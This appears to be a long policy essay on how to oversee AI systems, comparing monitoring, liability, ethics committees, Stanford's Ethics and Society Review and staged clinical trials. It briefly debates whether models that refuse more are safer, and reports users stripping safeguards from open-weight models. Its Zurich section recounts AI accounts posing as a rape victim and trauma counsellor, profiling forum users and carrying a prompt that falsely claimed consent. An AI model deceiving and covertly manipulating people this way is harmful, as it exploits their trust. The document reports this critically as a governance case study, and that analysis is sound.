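Software can monitor a model constantly at little cost. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions already retrains its benefits model when performance drops. A deployer could go further and have the software switch a model off when, say, fewer than 30% of its flags prove correct. A spam filter's errors show up quickly and hardly anyone disputes its purpose, so automatic monitoring may be all the oversight it needs.

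Monitoring works badly when errors are invisible. In the imaginary city whose model flags 150 of 1,000 applications, investigators learn about the 90 mistaken flags but never about the 40 problem cases that the model missed. To find those, someone must order investigations of applicants whom nobody suspects and be able to justify the intrusion. Monitoring also covers only what somebody chose to track. Amsterdam's bias analysis left out parenthood, so an automatic alarm based on the same list of characteristics would have missed any bias against parents.

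Legal liability gives developers and deployers a reason to look for problems without an official prompting them. But it takes effect after the harm, and only if the people harmed know about it, can show what caused it and can afford to sue. Individual Australians won appeals against debts raised under Robodebt, but the scheme continued. Mittelstadt (2019) points out in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that investigators can rarely trace a fault in an AI system to one person or action, since many people influence its design, training and configuration. Agents from several vendors that trigger one another's actions would make this even harder.

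Markets push sellers to improve when buyers can judge the product and suffer if it is bad. Many systems that judge people meet neither condition. Narayanan describes software that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews or simple games. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors check whether the scores predict job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a video tool, it scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Employers may still be content, because the software saves them money and applicants are the ones harmed by its mistakes. People claiming government benefits have even less influence, because they cannot apply to another government instead.

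The extra premise therefore holds only for some systems. It is strongest when errors are serious and hard to see, the people affected cannot go elsewhere, and people disagree about what counts as success. Even then, existing institutions can sometimes provide the oversight. In Amsterdam, an elected council and an official with authority over social affairs were enough to stop Smart Check.

In Robodebt, the department had the information and the power while the ombudsman had the duty to investigate, which shows the danger of splitting the three. An overseer need not run the system, but it must be able to make its operator comply.

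### When the danger is in the model

One might also object to the argument's first step, on the grounds that a good enough test of a model could deal with harms that come from the model itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this idea for most misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) they give the example of phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords. The email looks ordinary, and the harm lies in the web page it links to, which the model has no access to. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

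Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the model lacks the information to tell good uses from bad, so making it more cautious will block harmless requests and still miss harmful ones. They therefore want most defences against misuse to sit elsewhere, such as in email scanners, and want outside testers to look for new dangers early so that defenders can prepare. Safety engineers have a similar view of accidents. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* treats safety as a property of a whole system, which depends on its technological, physical and social context.

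Cullen O'Keefe (*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, 2024) replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements do not help anyone choose between them. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor concede that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them, and should not reproduce memorised copyrighted text.

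A correction to their essay helps O'Keefe's case. They first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, then removed it after a reader noted that a model can't tell whether the subject consented. But they still think it's worthwhile for a developer to block all nude images, because refusing some innocent requests is tolerable. By the same reasoning, whether to build a safeguard into a model depends on how much harm the safeguard's mistakes would do, as well as on whether the model can recognise a harmful request.

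Dangerous knowledge is a harder case, because a model that has learned how to make a pathogen more infectious carries that knowledge into every product built on it. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) argues that developers should combine limits on such abilities in the training data, the model's internal weights and the guardrails around the finished system, because none is sufficient alone. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in March 2024 that the hard part of a biological attack was the laboratory work, and that open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities. They were judging the models of the time, and models have since become much more capable.

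Personal data can travel with a model in the same way. If a hospital trains a text model on patients' letters and the model memorises one, every copy may be able to reproduce it, even after the hospital deletes the letter from its records. An output filter may hide the letter from ordinary users, but anyone with the model's weights can run it without the filter. The problem has to be addressed during training, for example by removing the letters from the training data or by adding the noise that differential privacy requires.

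Publishing a model's weights makes all this harder to undo. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can monitor requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. It can do none of these things to downloaded copies. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from a company that works with the AI developer Anthropic, notes that users can also strip out the model's safeguards. The two companies have studied a way to train a model that keeps dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, in separate compartments that the developer can remove.

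Model tests matter more in these cases because the period before release may be the only time anyone can act for everybody at once. But someone still has to decide who gets the virology compartment and on what evidence, since vaccine researchers may have good reasons to want it. Overseers of downloadable models therefore have to use much of their power before release, though a hospital that uses such a model can still withdraw its own system at any time.

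An institution can also justify confidence in something without changing it. In a discussion of *systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, a contributor compares a metal rod that meets a car-safety standard with an identical rod in a world that has no such standard. It would be foolish to build a car with the second rod, even though it is just as strong, because nobody has good grounds for trusting it.

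### Why shared principles did not suffice

Bioethicists have experience turning moral agreement into practice. By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for AI. Mittelstadt noted that these principles had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect patients' autonomy and act justly. He doubted that they would work as well for AI, because medicine has supports for them that AI development lacks.

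Doctors share the aim of promoting patients' health, and their *fiduciary* duties require them to put patients' interests first. Companies and their employees owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. Medicine also has a long record of misconduct to learn from. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated for decades. Ethics committees and professional boards turn medicine's broad principles into rules for particular cases. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise, whereas a programmer expelled from a professional association can go on writing software.

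The best evidence for Mittelstadt's view comes from research on codes of conduct in general. A meta-analysis he cites found that simply having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. Another study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on software engineers' everyday decisions. These findings are a good reason to want enforcement, but they are weaker evidence for committees, because a regulator, a court or a determined manager can also enforce rules.

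Mittelstadt anticipates the objection that hospitals and drug companies need money too, and answers that strict regulation stops medical institutions from putting profit before patients. If so, medicine may owe its success more to regulation than to its shared aims. The European Union has since adopted the AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for riskier uses, so the legal gap he described has narrowed.

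Carissa Véliz, in *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics*, thinks every technology company should have an ethics committee, as almost all hospitals now do. Virtually no hospitals had one before the 1970s. Her committee would include at least a technologist, an ethicist, a lawyer, an expert on risk and a member of the public. It could block grossly unethical projects, would advise on less clear-cut ones, and would follow up on projects after launch. In hospitals, a doctor may act against the committee's advice, but is likely to face worse consequences if things go wrong.

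The committee's independence is the weak point. Véliz wants members to keep their jobs whatever they recommend, and she wants publicly funded committees to supervise the company ones and take the hardest cases. Her concern was realistic, since Google had dissolved an AI ethics board in April 2019, a week after forming it. She also admits that technology is more political than medicine and more controlled by private companies, so the analogy is imperfect.

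An outside body can also get involved too late. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, argue that audits and standard documents about a model do little to change its developers' habits. They want developers to reflect on values and involve the people affected at every stage of a project. Amsterdam's Participation Council, the committee of benefit recipients, had its greatest influence before the model was finished.

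### Making a choice that the losers can accept

When a body chooses between competing criteria, those who lose from the choice will want to know why they should accept it. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin faced this question in health care, where officials must refuse to pay for some treatments and people agree that the sickest deserve priority but disagree about how much. Their answer, *accountability for reasonableness*, is a set of conditions for a fair decision procedure.

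The argument for institutions relies on a distinction between a right decision and a legitimate one, as Nyrup (2021) explains in *From General Principles to Procedural Values*. A person can think that a jury wrongly acquitted a defendant and still accept the verdict because the trial was fair. Informed consent, the usual way to settle hard choices in medicine, does not help much when one decision covers a whole population. Applicants cannot each choose their own fairness measure, just as patients cannot each choose how a hospital ranks its waiting list.

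Nyrup describes four conditions, which would apply to Amsterdam's choice of a fairness measure roughly as follows.

| Condition | What it requires | In Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The public can see the reasons for a decision | The city explains why it compared the share of each group wrongly flagged, and not the false discovery rate |
| Relevance | The reasons are ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms they can all justify, would accept as bearing on the matter | The burden on innocent applicants counts, and so does the cost of wasted investigations |
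| Revision and appeals | People can challenge a decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it | Parents can ask the city to add them to the groups it checks |
| Enforcement | Public or voluntary regulation ensures that the other three conditions hold | Someone outside the project team can make the city respond |

This is a reason to have institutions even if models work well and do not drift. Even a perfectly stable system embodies a disputed choice, and people can challenge that choice only if somebody remains to hear them. Narayanan finds this protection missing in many welfare fraud cases, where automated systems accused people on flawed data and gave them no chance to appeal. However, Daniels and Sabin's conditions do not require a special AI committee. A court or an ombudsman might hear the appeals if it can obtain the reasons for the decision.

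According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* (2015), a plan for a study of local health authorities in England, accountability for reasonableness assumes that people find it easier to agree on a fair process than on principles. This may not hold for those who expect to lose under any process the authorities design. Decision-makers may also meet the approach's conditions only partly. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* examined a Canadian programme for managing waiting times. Officials had tried to use justifiable reasons, including scientific evidence, but they didn't state or apply them consistently, and the public took no part in the decisions. Nobody could therefore tell whether patients would have found the same reasons relevant.

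A legitimate procedure can also produce an unfair result. Nunes and Rego (2013) raise this worry in *Priority Setting in Health Care* and want to add a substantive standard of equal opportunity to the procedure. Nyrup reports that some later writers instead propose further procedural conditions, such as that all affected groups should contribute and that organisers should actively offset differences in knowledge and power. He suggests that decision-makers in digital health may also need encouragement to ask whether a technology addresses the right problem, which was the issue behind the Participation Council's complaint about Smart Check.

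The conditions also help decide who should hold the power. *Who decides who goes first?* (2025) argues that the choice of decision-maker in health care should depend on who can meet the requirements of a fair procedure. A vendor that treats its model's design as a trade secret would struggle to publish its reasons, so by this standard it should not have the final say on how the model treats patients. A public hospital is better placed to meet those requirements if its contract with the vendor gives it the necessary information.

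### The case against more oversight

Liao and Blumenthal-Barby regret that health systems have cut the average time they take to buy AI from 8.0 to 6.6 months, because this leaves less time for scrutiny. They do not estimate what patients gain from getting a good tool sooner, though each month of review delays its use by a month.

Whether a review does more good than harm can depend on how often it catches bad tools, as an invented example shows. A hospital reviews ten tools, and each review takes three months. Nine of the tools work, and each would prevent two serious injuries a month. The tenth would cause 100 serious injuries before anyone noticed. Delaying the nine good tools allows 9 × 3 × 2 = 54 injuries that they would have prevented. A review that always catches the bad tool prevents 100, so it does much more good than harm. A review that catches it half the time prevents 50 on average,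 so it does slightly more harm than good.

If the hospital monitored its tools well enough to stop the bad one after 20 injuries, even a perfect three-month review would do more harm than it prevented. Continuous monitoring can partly replace slow approval, so the editorial's demand for monitoring weakens its complaint about fast purchasing. But monitoring can do this only if someone can reverse the harm or stop it quickly. The argument for a long review is therefore much stronger before a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights.

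A position called *acceleration ethics* goes further and holds that more innovation is the better answer to the risks of innovation. Some past cases support this. Email scanners have done a great deal to contain phishing. Retraining removed most of the bias from the American health-care model, whereas switching it off would have left patients without the extra care. A better model can also narrow several fairness gaps at once, which a committee cannot do by choosing among fairness measures.

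But outside researchers had to discover that bias before anyone could improve the model, and people are harmed while they wait for improvements. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the rest of society often pays for defences against misuse, while developers collect the profits. A developer who doesn't pay for the harm has less reason to develop a remedy. Acceleration ethics is therefore most convincing for faults that are visible, reversible and costly to the company that can fix them.

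Pinacho-Davidson accepts the need for continuous oversight but would direct most of the effort at applications. In *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026), he argues that outsiders can learn little about how the large developers govern themselves or how their models work inside, but can observe an application, which has known users, a defined purpose and a legal system around it. He would first probe the underlying model for general weaknesses, such as a tendency to give harmful answers. He would then test the application using knowledge of the organisation's rules and users, because the same weakness may be trivial in one product and dangerous in another. The application would also create a digitally signed record of the sources and components behind each significant response, so that auditors could later reconstruct how it was produced.

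This is good advice for an organisation that rents a model and cannot inspect it, and it fits the finding that much of the risk lies outside the model. But it places the work on deployers, and a small clinic may lack the staff or money to test an application every time the vendor changes the model. Deployers also cannot fix every problem they find. A hospital might discover that its agent misreads the drug histories of patients who take more than ten medicines. It can stop using the agent for those patients, but only the developer can retrain the underlying model, and the hospital needs a contract or a regulator to make the developer do so.

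## What can AI oversight take from research ethics committees?

Universities and hospitals have run standing research ethics committees, which Americans call institutional review boards (IRBs), for half a century. A committee must approve a study on people before it starts. These committees are the closest existing equivalent to the bodies that Liao and Blumenthal-Barby want hospitals to set up for AI, so their record gives some idea of what to expect.

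### Where the committees came from

The Nuremberg Code comes from the 1947 judgment in which American judges convicted Nazi doctors. The first of its ten principles makes voluntary consent essential, but nobody was responsible for enforcing the code. The Tuskegee study, which the US Public Health Service had begun in 1932, continued. Its staff did not tell the hundreds of black men with syphilis their diagnosis, and they withheld treatment even after penicillin became the standard cure. A panel of experts reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue, and it ended in 1972 after a newspaper reported on it.

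Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. The act required institutions that wanted federal money for health research on people to have a review board, and it set up a national commission to work out the principles behind the rules. The commission's Belmont Report, published in 1979, named three principles. *Respect for persons* means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protecting those who cannot. *Beneficence* means keeping risks low and making sure the likely benefits justify them. *Justice* means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, which the Tuskegee researchers had not done. Federal agencies later adopted a shared regulation, the Common Rule, that applies these principles to the research they fund.

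From the start, the reach of the American system has therefore depended on who funds the research. A company that pays for its own research on people falls outside the Common Rule, although separate rules apply if it is testing a drug or medical device.

### A review, step by step

Suppose a university team wants to test whether a chatbot helps people fill in benefit applications. The team sends a research ethics committee its consent form, any questionnaires, and a description of whom it will recruit and how, what participants will do, what could go wrong and how it will store the data.

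Someone first checks whether the project needs review, since American rules exempt several kinds of low-risk study. A single experienced committee member can approve many others, and the full committee considers the rest. The committee must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members may not vote on their own projects.

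To approve the study, the committee must find that the team has minimised the risks and chosen participants fairly, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. The team must also obtain consent and protect privacy, with extra safeguards for people who are easy to pressure. In this study, the committee might notice that bad advice could cost a participant a month's money, and ask for a human adviser to check each form before it goes in. The committee can approve the project, require changes or refuse, though refusals are rare.

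Oversight continues after approval. The team needs permission before it changes the study, unless it must act at once to protect participants, and it must report unexpected problems. The ethics committee reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, and some clinical trials also have a data monitoring committee that examines results as they accumulate. The ethics committee can suspend or end its approval if the team breaks the conditions or participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

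This last power depends on the committee having good information. Knight, Shibani and Vincent (2024), in *Ethical AI governance*, describe committees as governing at one point in time and then relying mainly on researchers' periodic reports and participants' complaints. The person best placed to report a problem is often a researcher whose project would be stopped as a result.

### The harms that American committees must leave aside

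Under the Common Rule, a committee weighing a study's risks "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research." In the chatbot study, it may consider the risk that a participant gets bad advice, but not the risk that a government will later replace its advisers with the chatbot and leave no help for people who cannot type.

Much AI research never reaches an ethics committee. A study counts as research on human subjects only if the researchers interact with living people or use private information that identifies them, and a team that trains a model on anonymous records does neither. If a university had built the American health-care model that underestimated black patients' needs, using old insurance claims with the names removed, probably no committee would have reviewed it. Even if one had, the patients harmed when the finished model scored them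 years later would have been outside its remit, because they weren't participants in the study.

There is a good reason for the restriction. The regulation gives effects on public policy as its example of a long-range effect. Without the restriction, a committee could block a study of whether benefit cuts push people into work because its members disliked the policy that the results might support. Five or ten academics are also poorly placed to forecast the social consequences of a discovery. But AI research often produces a working tool as well as knowledge, and a company can use that tool without doing further research that a committee would review.

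The gap appears to be large. An official advisory committee on research protections has recognised that a significant portion of American AI research falls outside the definition, according to Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Samuel and Derrick (2019), in *Defining ethical standards for the application of digital tools*, write that British committees do not review much of the health research that uses AI, because it relies on public social media posts or anonymous records. Their evidence for this was Samuel's own unpublished work. Among studies using data from the discussion website Reddit, 13.9% mentioned an ethics board or something similar, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*

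Other countries set the scope of review differently. Australian committees, for example, also judge a project's merit and integrity. But in any country, an organisation that uses a tool to run its services may not face review, because it is not usually doing research. Amsterdam's pilot on real welfare applicants looks much like an experiment, but none of its reported approvals came from a research ethics committee. American rules go further and exempt many government studies of public benefit programmes.

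### Do the committees protect people?

In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American research ethics boards. The boards differed in how they applied the same regulations, how long they took and what they decided, even when they reviewed the same study. None of the 43 studies measured how well the boards protected participants.

Whether research ethics committees work is hard to study because almost all the relevant research goes through one, so there is nothing to compare it with. Committees may also do much of their good by discouraging people from proposing bad studies, which nobody can count. Researchers know little even about how committees reach decisions. For *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, Morton (2021) sat in on discussions of 17 applications, partly because so few people had looked at this closely.

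The delay committees cause is easier to see than the harm they prevent. Grohmann (2025), who heads a research ethics committee in Austria, reports in *EthicAlly* that committees face a growing number of applications with limited staff and pressure to answer faster. She has built a language-model tool that flags likely problems before researchers submit and leaves the decision to people. The evidence on research committees doesn't show how often a review catches a harmful project, so it cannot settle whether the delay is worthwhile. Anyone who cites research committees as proof that AI needs committees is therefore relying more on history and common sense than on measured results.

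Social scientists have complained about research ethics committees since the 1960s. Rules written for medical experiments fit badly when an anthropologist spends a year in a village and cannot say in advance whom she will talk to or about what. Critics call the spread of these rules "ethics creep" and say it turns moral thinking into box-ticking. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) make a related complaint about research in general, arguing that some researchers treat approval as a hurdle and that committees should also review studies after they end.

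Defenders of ethics committees reply that the fault lies in how particular committees work, and that a committee can fix it by talking to researchers early and including people who know the discipline. Knight and colleagues cite a British study in which many education researchers described good experiences with their committees, although some doubted that reviewers understood their methods. Grohmann adds that researchers can also be harmed by a lack of review. Austrian law requires review for medical research but not for social science, and some social scientists who want a review cannot find a committee to do it, which hurts them when journals and funders ask for proof of approval.

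Both sides have a point, but they describe different problems, and the difference matters for AI. A committee that asks an anthropologist silly questions can improve with better manners and more expertise, but these won't help if a rule puts the main danger outside the committee's remit.

### AI projects in front of an ordinary committee

Knight and colleagues studied how existing research ethics committees handle AI projects. They searched the ethics applications at their own university in Sydney from 2015 onwards, obtained 11 that involved AI, and interviewed five of the researchers. They concluded that existing committees can effectively support ethical thinking about AI research, and that new guidance should be added to this system instead of a separate one.

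One of the five needed video of a site where people were present. The review raised the question of whether those people had agreed to appear. The researcher used footage that someone else had recorded, from angles the researcher would not have chosen, and filtered to remove the people. The committees were made for this kind of problem, and the process dealt with it, though the data were somewhat worse as a result.

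The same interviews also suggest the limits of the system. The applications drew on Australia's general rules for research on people, while its national AI ethics principles came up only once. One researcher said that because the university sets the data storage rules, "I don't need to make any ethical decision." Another found the process rigorous but thought it did not reflect what AI means for society as a whole. Most of the five researchers were studying how organisations use AI, and only two were building tools. These five interviews at one university show that a committee can handle such projects, but they show little about how it would handle riskier ones.

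### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020, Stanford University tried to fill the gap with a second body, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). It considers risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and leaves protecting participants to the IRB. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year.

The founders of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) had noticed that most AI researchers never need permission from an institutional review board, but nearly all of them need money. They reached an agreement with a Stanford institute that funds AI research. The institute judges proposals on their merits, sends the ones it wants to fund to the ESR, and releases no money until the ESR has finished its review. The institute kept the final decision, so the ESR can delay a project and recommend against it but cannot veto it.

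Each applicant writes a statement of a page or more. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the ESR added a second part, where applicants must state a principle for reducing the risk and show how their design follows it. At least two academics read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different one. The panel has included anthropologists, philosophers, historians, doctors and computer scientists. Readers rate their concern from 1 to 5 for internal use, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. Applicants receive anonymous comments, and some must reply and revise until the panel is satisfied.

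In the first year the ESR handled 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond, and three of those ten went through several rounds. It eventually supported every project.

One large project planned to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers and whose children would be in the data. It also warned that a system trained to keep students enrolled for longer might learn to concentrate on those who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them on diverse groups of students and work with experts on educational equality.

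Another team wanted to detect stress in workers, which an oppressive employer could abuse. Its first statement promised only to take privacy seriously. After a meeting with one of the ESR's chairs, the team agreed to explain the privacy protections in every paper it published. Those explanations may influence other engineers, but they would not restrain an employer who bought a similar product.

The founders counted the concerns in the 35 small proposals. The panel's column covers only issues that the applicants had not raised themselves.

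| Concern | Raised by applicants | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Data, participants or users who do not represent everyone affected | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Leaving affected people out of the design | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

In 26 of the 35 proposals, the panel found risks that the applicants had not listed, but its members suggested specific ways to reduce a risk in only six cases. One medical researcher complained that the ESR had not helped with the hard part, which was deciding whether a project's benefits outweighed its dangers.

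Researchers from 23 of the 35 projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, though 37% of those who had not had to revise would do so only if required. Overall, 58% said the ESR had influenced the design of their project. In longer interviews covering 15 projects, only four people could name a concrete change they had made. One team had reorganised a study of buildings and well-being around privacy. Another researcher said the panel's advice might have changed the project if the data had not already been collected.

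These results are encouraging for a process that requires about a page of writing, but they are self-reported. Bernstein and colleagues point out that they had no record of the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Nobody compared the finished projects with similar ones that had skipped the review. The panel also approved every project, perhaps because the conversations fixed every serious problem, or perhaps because panel members find it hard to turn down colleagues.

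Stanford HAI (2024), which funds the proposals, reported in a submission to the US National Science Foundation that the ESR had reviewed more than 160 of them, worth over $67 million, by November 2024. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and the worsening of existing inequalities in 60%. Privacy came up in 45%, compared with five of the 35 small projects in the first year, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the first-year count classed participants' data privacy as a matter for an IRB.

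The form also changed, because researchers in the first year had found the instructions vague. The new version lists common risks with examples, and asks who could be harmed and what the team will do about it. This seems to have helped a team that planned to predict which new chemicals are toxic. Working through the examples, the researchers realised that someone could use their tool to design poisons. The panel thought publishing guidance on proper use and monitoring users would not be enough. The team consulted government officials and industry, found the existing advice inadequate and went back to the ESR, which began to develop its own framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

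Panel members were used to marking other people's work and at first behaved like referees. The ESR now describes their role as coaching, although it still tells the funder when it thinks a project's risks outweigh its benefits. The process remains difficult to scale up. One founder, the bioethicist David Magnus, told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, in *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, that reviewing 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000.

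Larger bodies have also tied review to funding. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme put every proposal in line for funding through an ethics procedure. AI conferences have instead tied review to publication. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others on conditions. By the time a conference reviews a paper, the researchers have already collected the data and trained the model, so it can do little more than demand changes to the paper.

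### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The fake accounts' personas included a rape victim, a counsellor for abuse victims and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. A second AI model guessed users' age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts so that the replies could be tailored to them.

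This case should have suited a research ethics committee, because it had real participants, a plan and an end date, and the danger to participants arose during the study.

In April 2024, the ethics committee of the University of Zurich's arts and social sciences faculty reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. One of the project's four studies would use AI agents in online forums, including Reddit's, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was sound, and complying with those rules would have prevented the experiment. But the committee's opinions are "not legally binding", a university spokesperson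 said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The project also changed after the review. According to Notebookcheck, the forum's volunteer moderators accused the researchers of replacing the arguments based on general values, which the committee had considered, with personalised arguments, which it had not. The instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Swissinfo reports in *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the university held the researchers responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began. The university still gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The canton's data protection commissioner was at first unsure whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

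In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst described what she would have checked. Researchers may study people without asking them only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method would answer the question and the knowledge is worth it. They must tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. To study a community, they also need permission from whoever is in charge of it, as they would in a school.

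The researchers' defence addresses some of these conditions. They said that telling people would have made the study impossible, that a person had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. But OpenAI had already measured its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone. That method is only a partial substitute, because it cannot show whether real users change their minds. The defence looks weak on risk. Hurst thought that having a machine pose as a trauma therapist probably ruled out calling the study low-risk, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. She admitted that she might not have foreseen this when reading the proposal.

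The moderators complained and asked the university to stop publication. The university replied that it had no power to do this, and that the risks were minimal and did not justify suppressing important findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers then decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025).

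Binding approval would have helped. A committee with that power could have withheld permission until the forum's moderators agreed, and the switch to personalised arguments would have needed a second approval. But a researcher who changes jobs can leave a committee's reach unless the next employer or the funder also insists on review. The committee would also still have been judging a written plan. The fake identities and the false statement about consent were part of the AI's instructions, and only someone who asked to see those instructions or a sample of the comments would have found them.

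Companies can also run such experiments without a university. In 2014 Facebook faced criticism for secretly changing what thousands of users saw in their news feeds to test the effect on their moods. In most places, a social media company repeating the Zurich study on its own users, with its own money, would not need approval from a research ethics committee.

### What carries over to AI systems in use

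AI oversight can easily adopt the practice of making funding conditional on ethics approval. A hospital or a city pays for most of its AI systems, so it can withhold the first payment until a review is complete, as Stanford does with grants. The buyer has less leverage after paying, so it should also require a review at each contract renewal. The ESR similarly re-examines projects alongside their annual grant reports. This approach can influence a company that develops a system with its own money only through its customers.

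AI oversight committees can also include outside members, but they need more of them than American research rules require. A single unaffiliated member on a committee of five is easy to outvote. Bernstein and colleagues name the absence of community representatives as an obvious limitation of the ESR. Amsterdam's Participation Council represented the people affected by the welfare model but could only advise. A committee overseeing a benefits tool could give claimants' representatives several voting seats.

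The power to suspend is what Zurich most clearly lacked. To use that power over an AI system, a committee needs information that doesn't depend on the operator admitting problems. For example, a benefits agency could send the committee monthly figures on how many flags its investigators upheld in each group. The duty to seek permission for changes is also useful, but the rules must define what counts as a change, because a vendor may update a model every few weeks and a committee that examined every update would have no time for other work.

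The idea of a research subject does not transfer to AI oversight. A study has a list of participants, who can read a form, refuse and leave. Someone who needs a benefit advance and refuses to be scored by an AI system would presumably have to go without the money, so consent would mean little. Some of the people affected never interact with the system, such as a patient who misses out on extra care because a model ranked someone else higher. An AI committee therefore has to work out who is at risk without the recruitment plan that a research committee can start from.

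Research ethics committees also rely on studies ending, which limits the harm even when nobody is watching closely. A deployed AI system may run for as long as it is convenient. Samuel and Derrick propose a second review when a research project becomes a tool for public use, in which a national committee would check the data, the algorithm and the evidence that the tool works. They cite a Dutch law that lets police predict a suspect's appearance from DNA only with tests that have passed a review for that purpose. At the time, the approved tests covered hair and eye colour.

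That would close the gap between the laboratory and the public, which neither an IRB nor the ESR covers. Samuel and Derrick use Google Flu Trends as a warning. It estimated the spread of influenza from people's internet searches and missed the peak of the 2013 season in the United States. The program was already in use by then, so the committee could have caught the failure only if it had kept reviewing the program after release. Samuel and Derrick suggest that the committee might issue provisional licences for algorithms that change as they take in new data, but they leave open how that would work.

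## What can AI oversight take from clinical trials and drug safety?

Research ethics committees mostly judge plans, but drug companies and regulators also have to learn what a drug does once people take it. They give the drug to patients in stages, review results while a trial is running, and collect reports of harm for as long as the drug is on sale. These methods may also help oversee algorithms that keep changing after release.

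### Exposing people in stages

After testing a drug in the laboratory and on animals, a company gives it to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose (phase 1). It then tries the drug on up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work (phase 2). In phase 3, researchers assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison, such as the existing treatment. Because the assignment is random, a difference in outcomes too large to be due to chance is good evidence that the drug caused it. After approval, researchers look for harms that are too rare or too slow to show up earlier (phase 4).

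Hospitals can introduce an AI tool in similar steps. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* groups the ways of running a tool by how its output affects care, and these groups roughly match the phases of drug trials.

| Drug testing | Closest step for an AI tool | Patients its mistakes can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Tests on stored records | None |
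| No equivalent | Silent trial: the tool runs on live cases, but the people making decisions do not see its output | None |
| Phases 1 and 2 | Small pilot in which staff review each output before using it | A few |
| Phase 3 | Randomised trial | Those in the group that gets the tool |
| Phase 4 | Routine use with monitoring, in which the tool may act first and staff review afterwards | All |

Unlike a drug, an AI model can be tested on patients without affecting them, in what is called a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a Toronto children's hospital. The model uses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by poor drainage, to predict which infants will need surgery. Doctors hoped it would spare the others painful tests.

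The model scored an AUROC of 0.90 on images held back from the original data. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen kidney that needs surgery above a randomly chosen one that does not, so guessing scores 0.50. From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on new patients while doctors treated them as usual. Its AUROC fell to 0.50, and it flagged all 523 kidneys.

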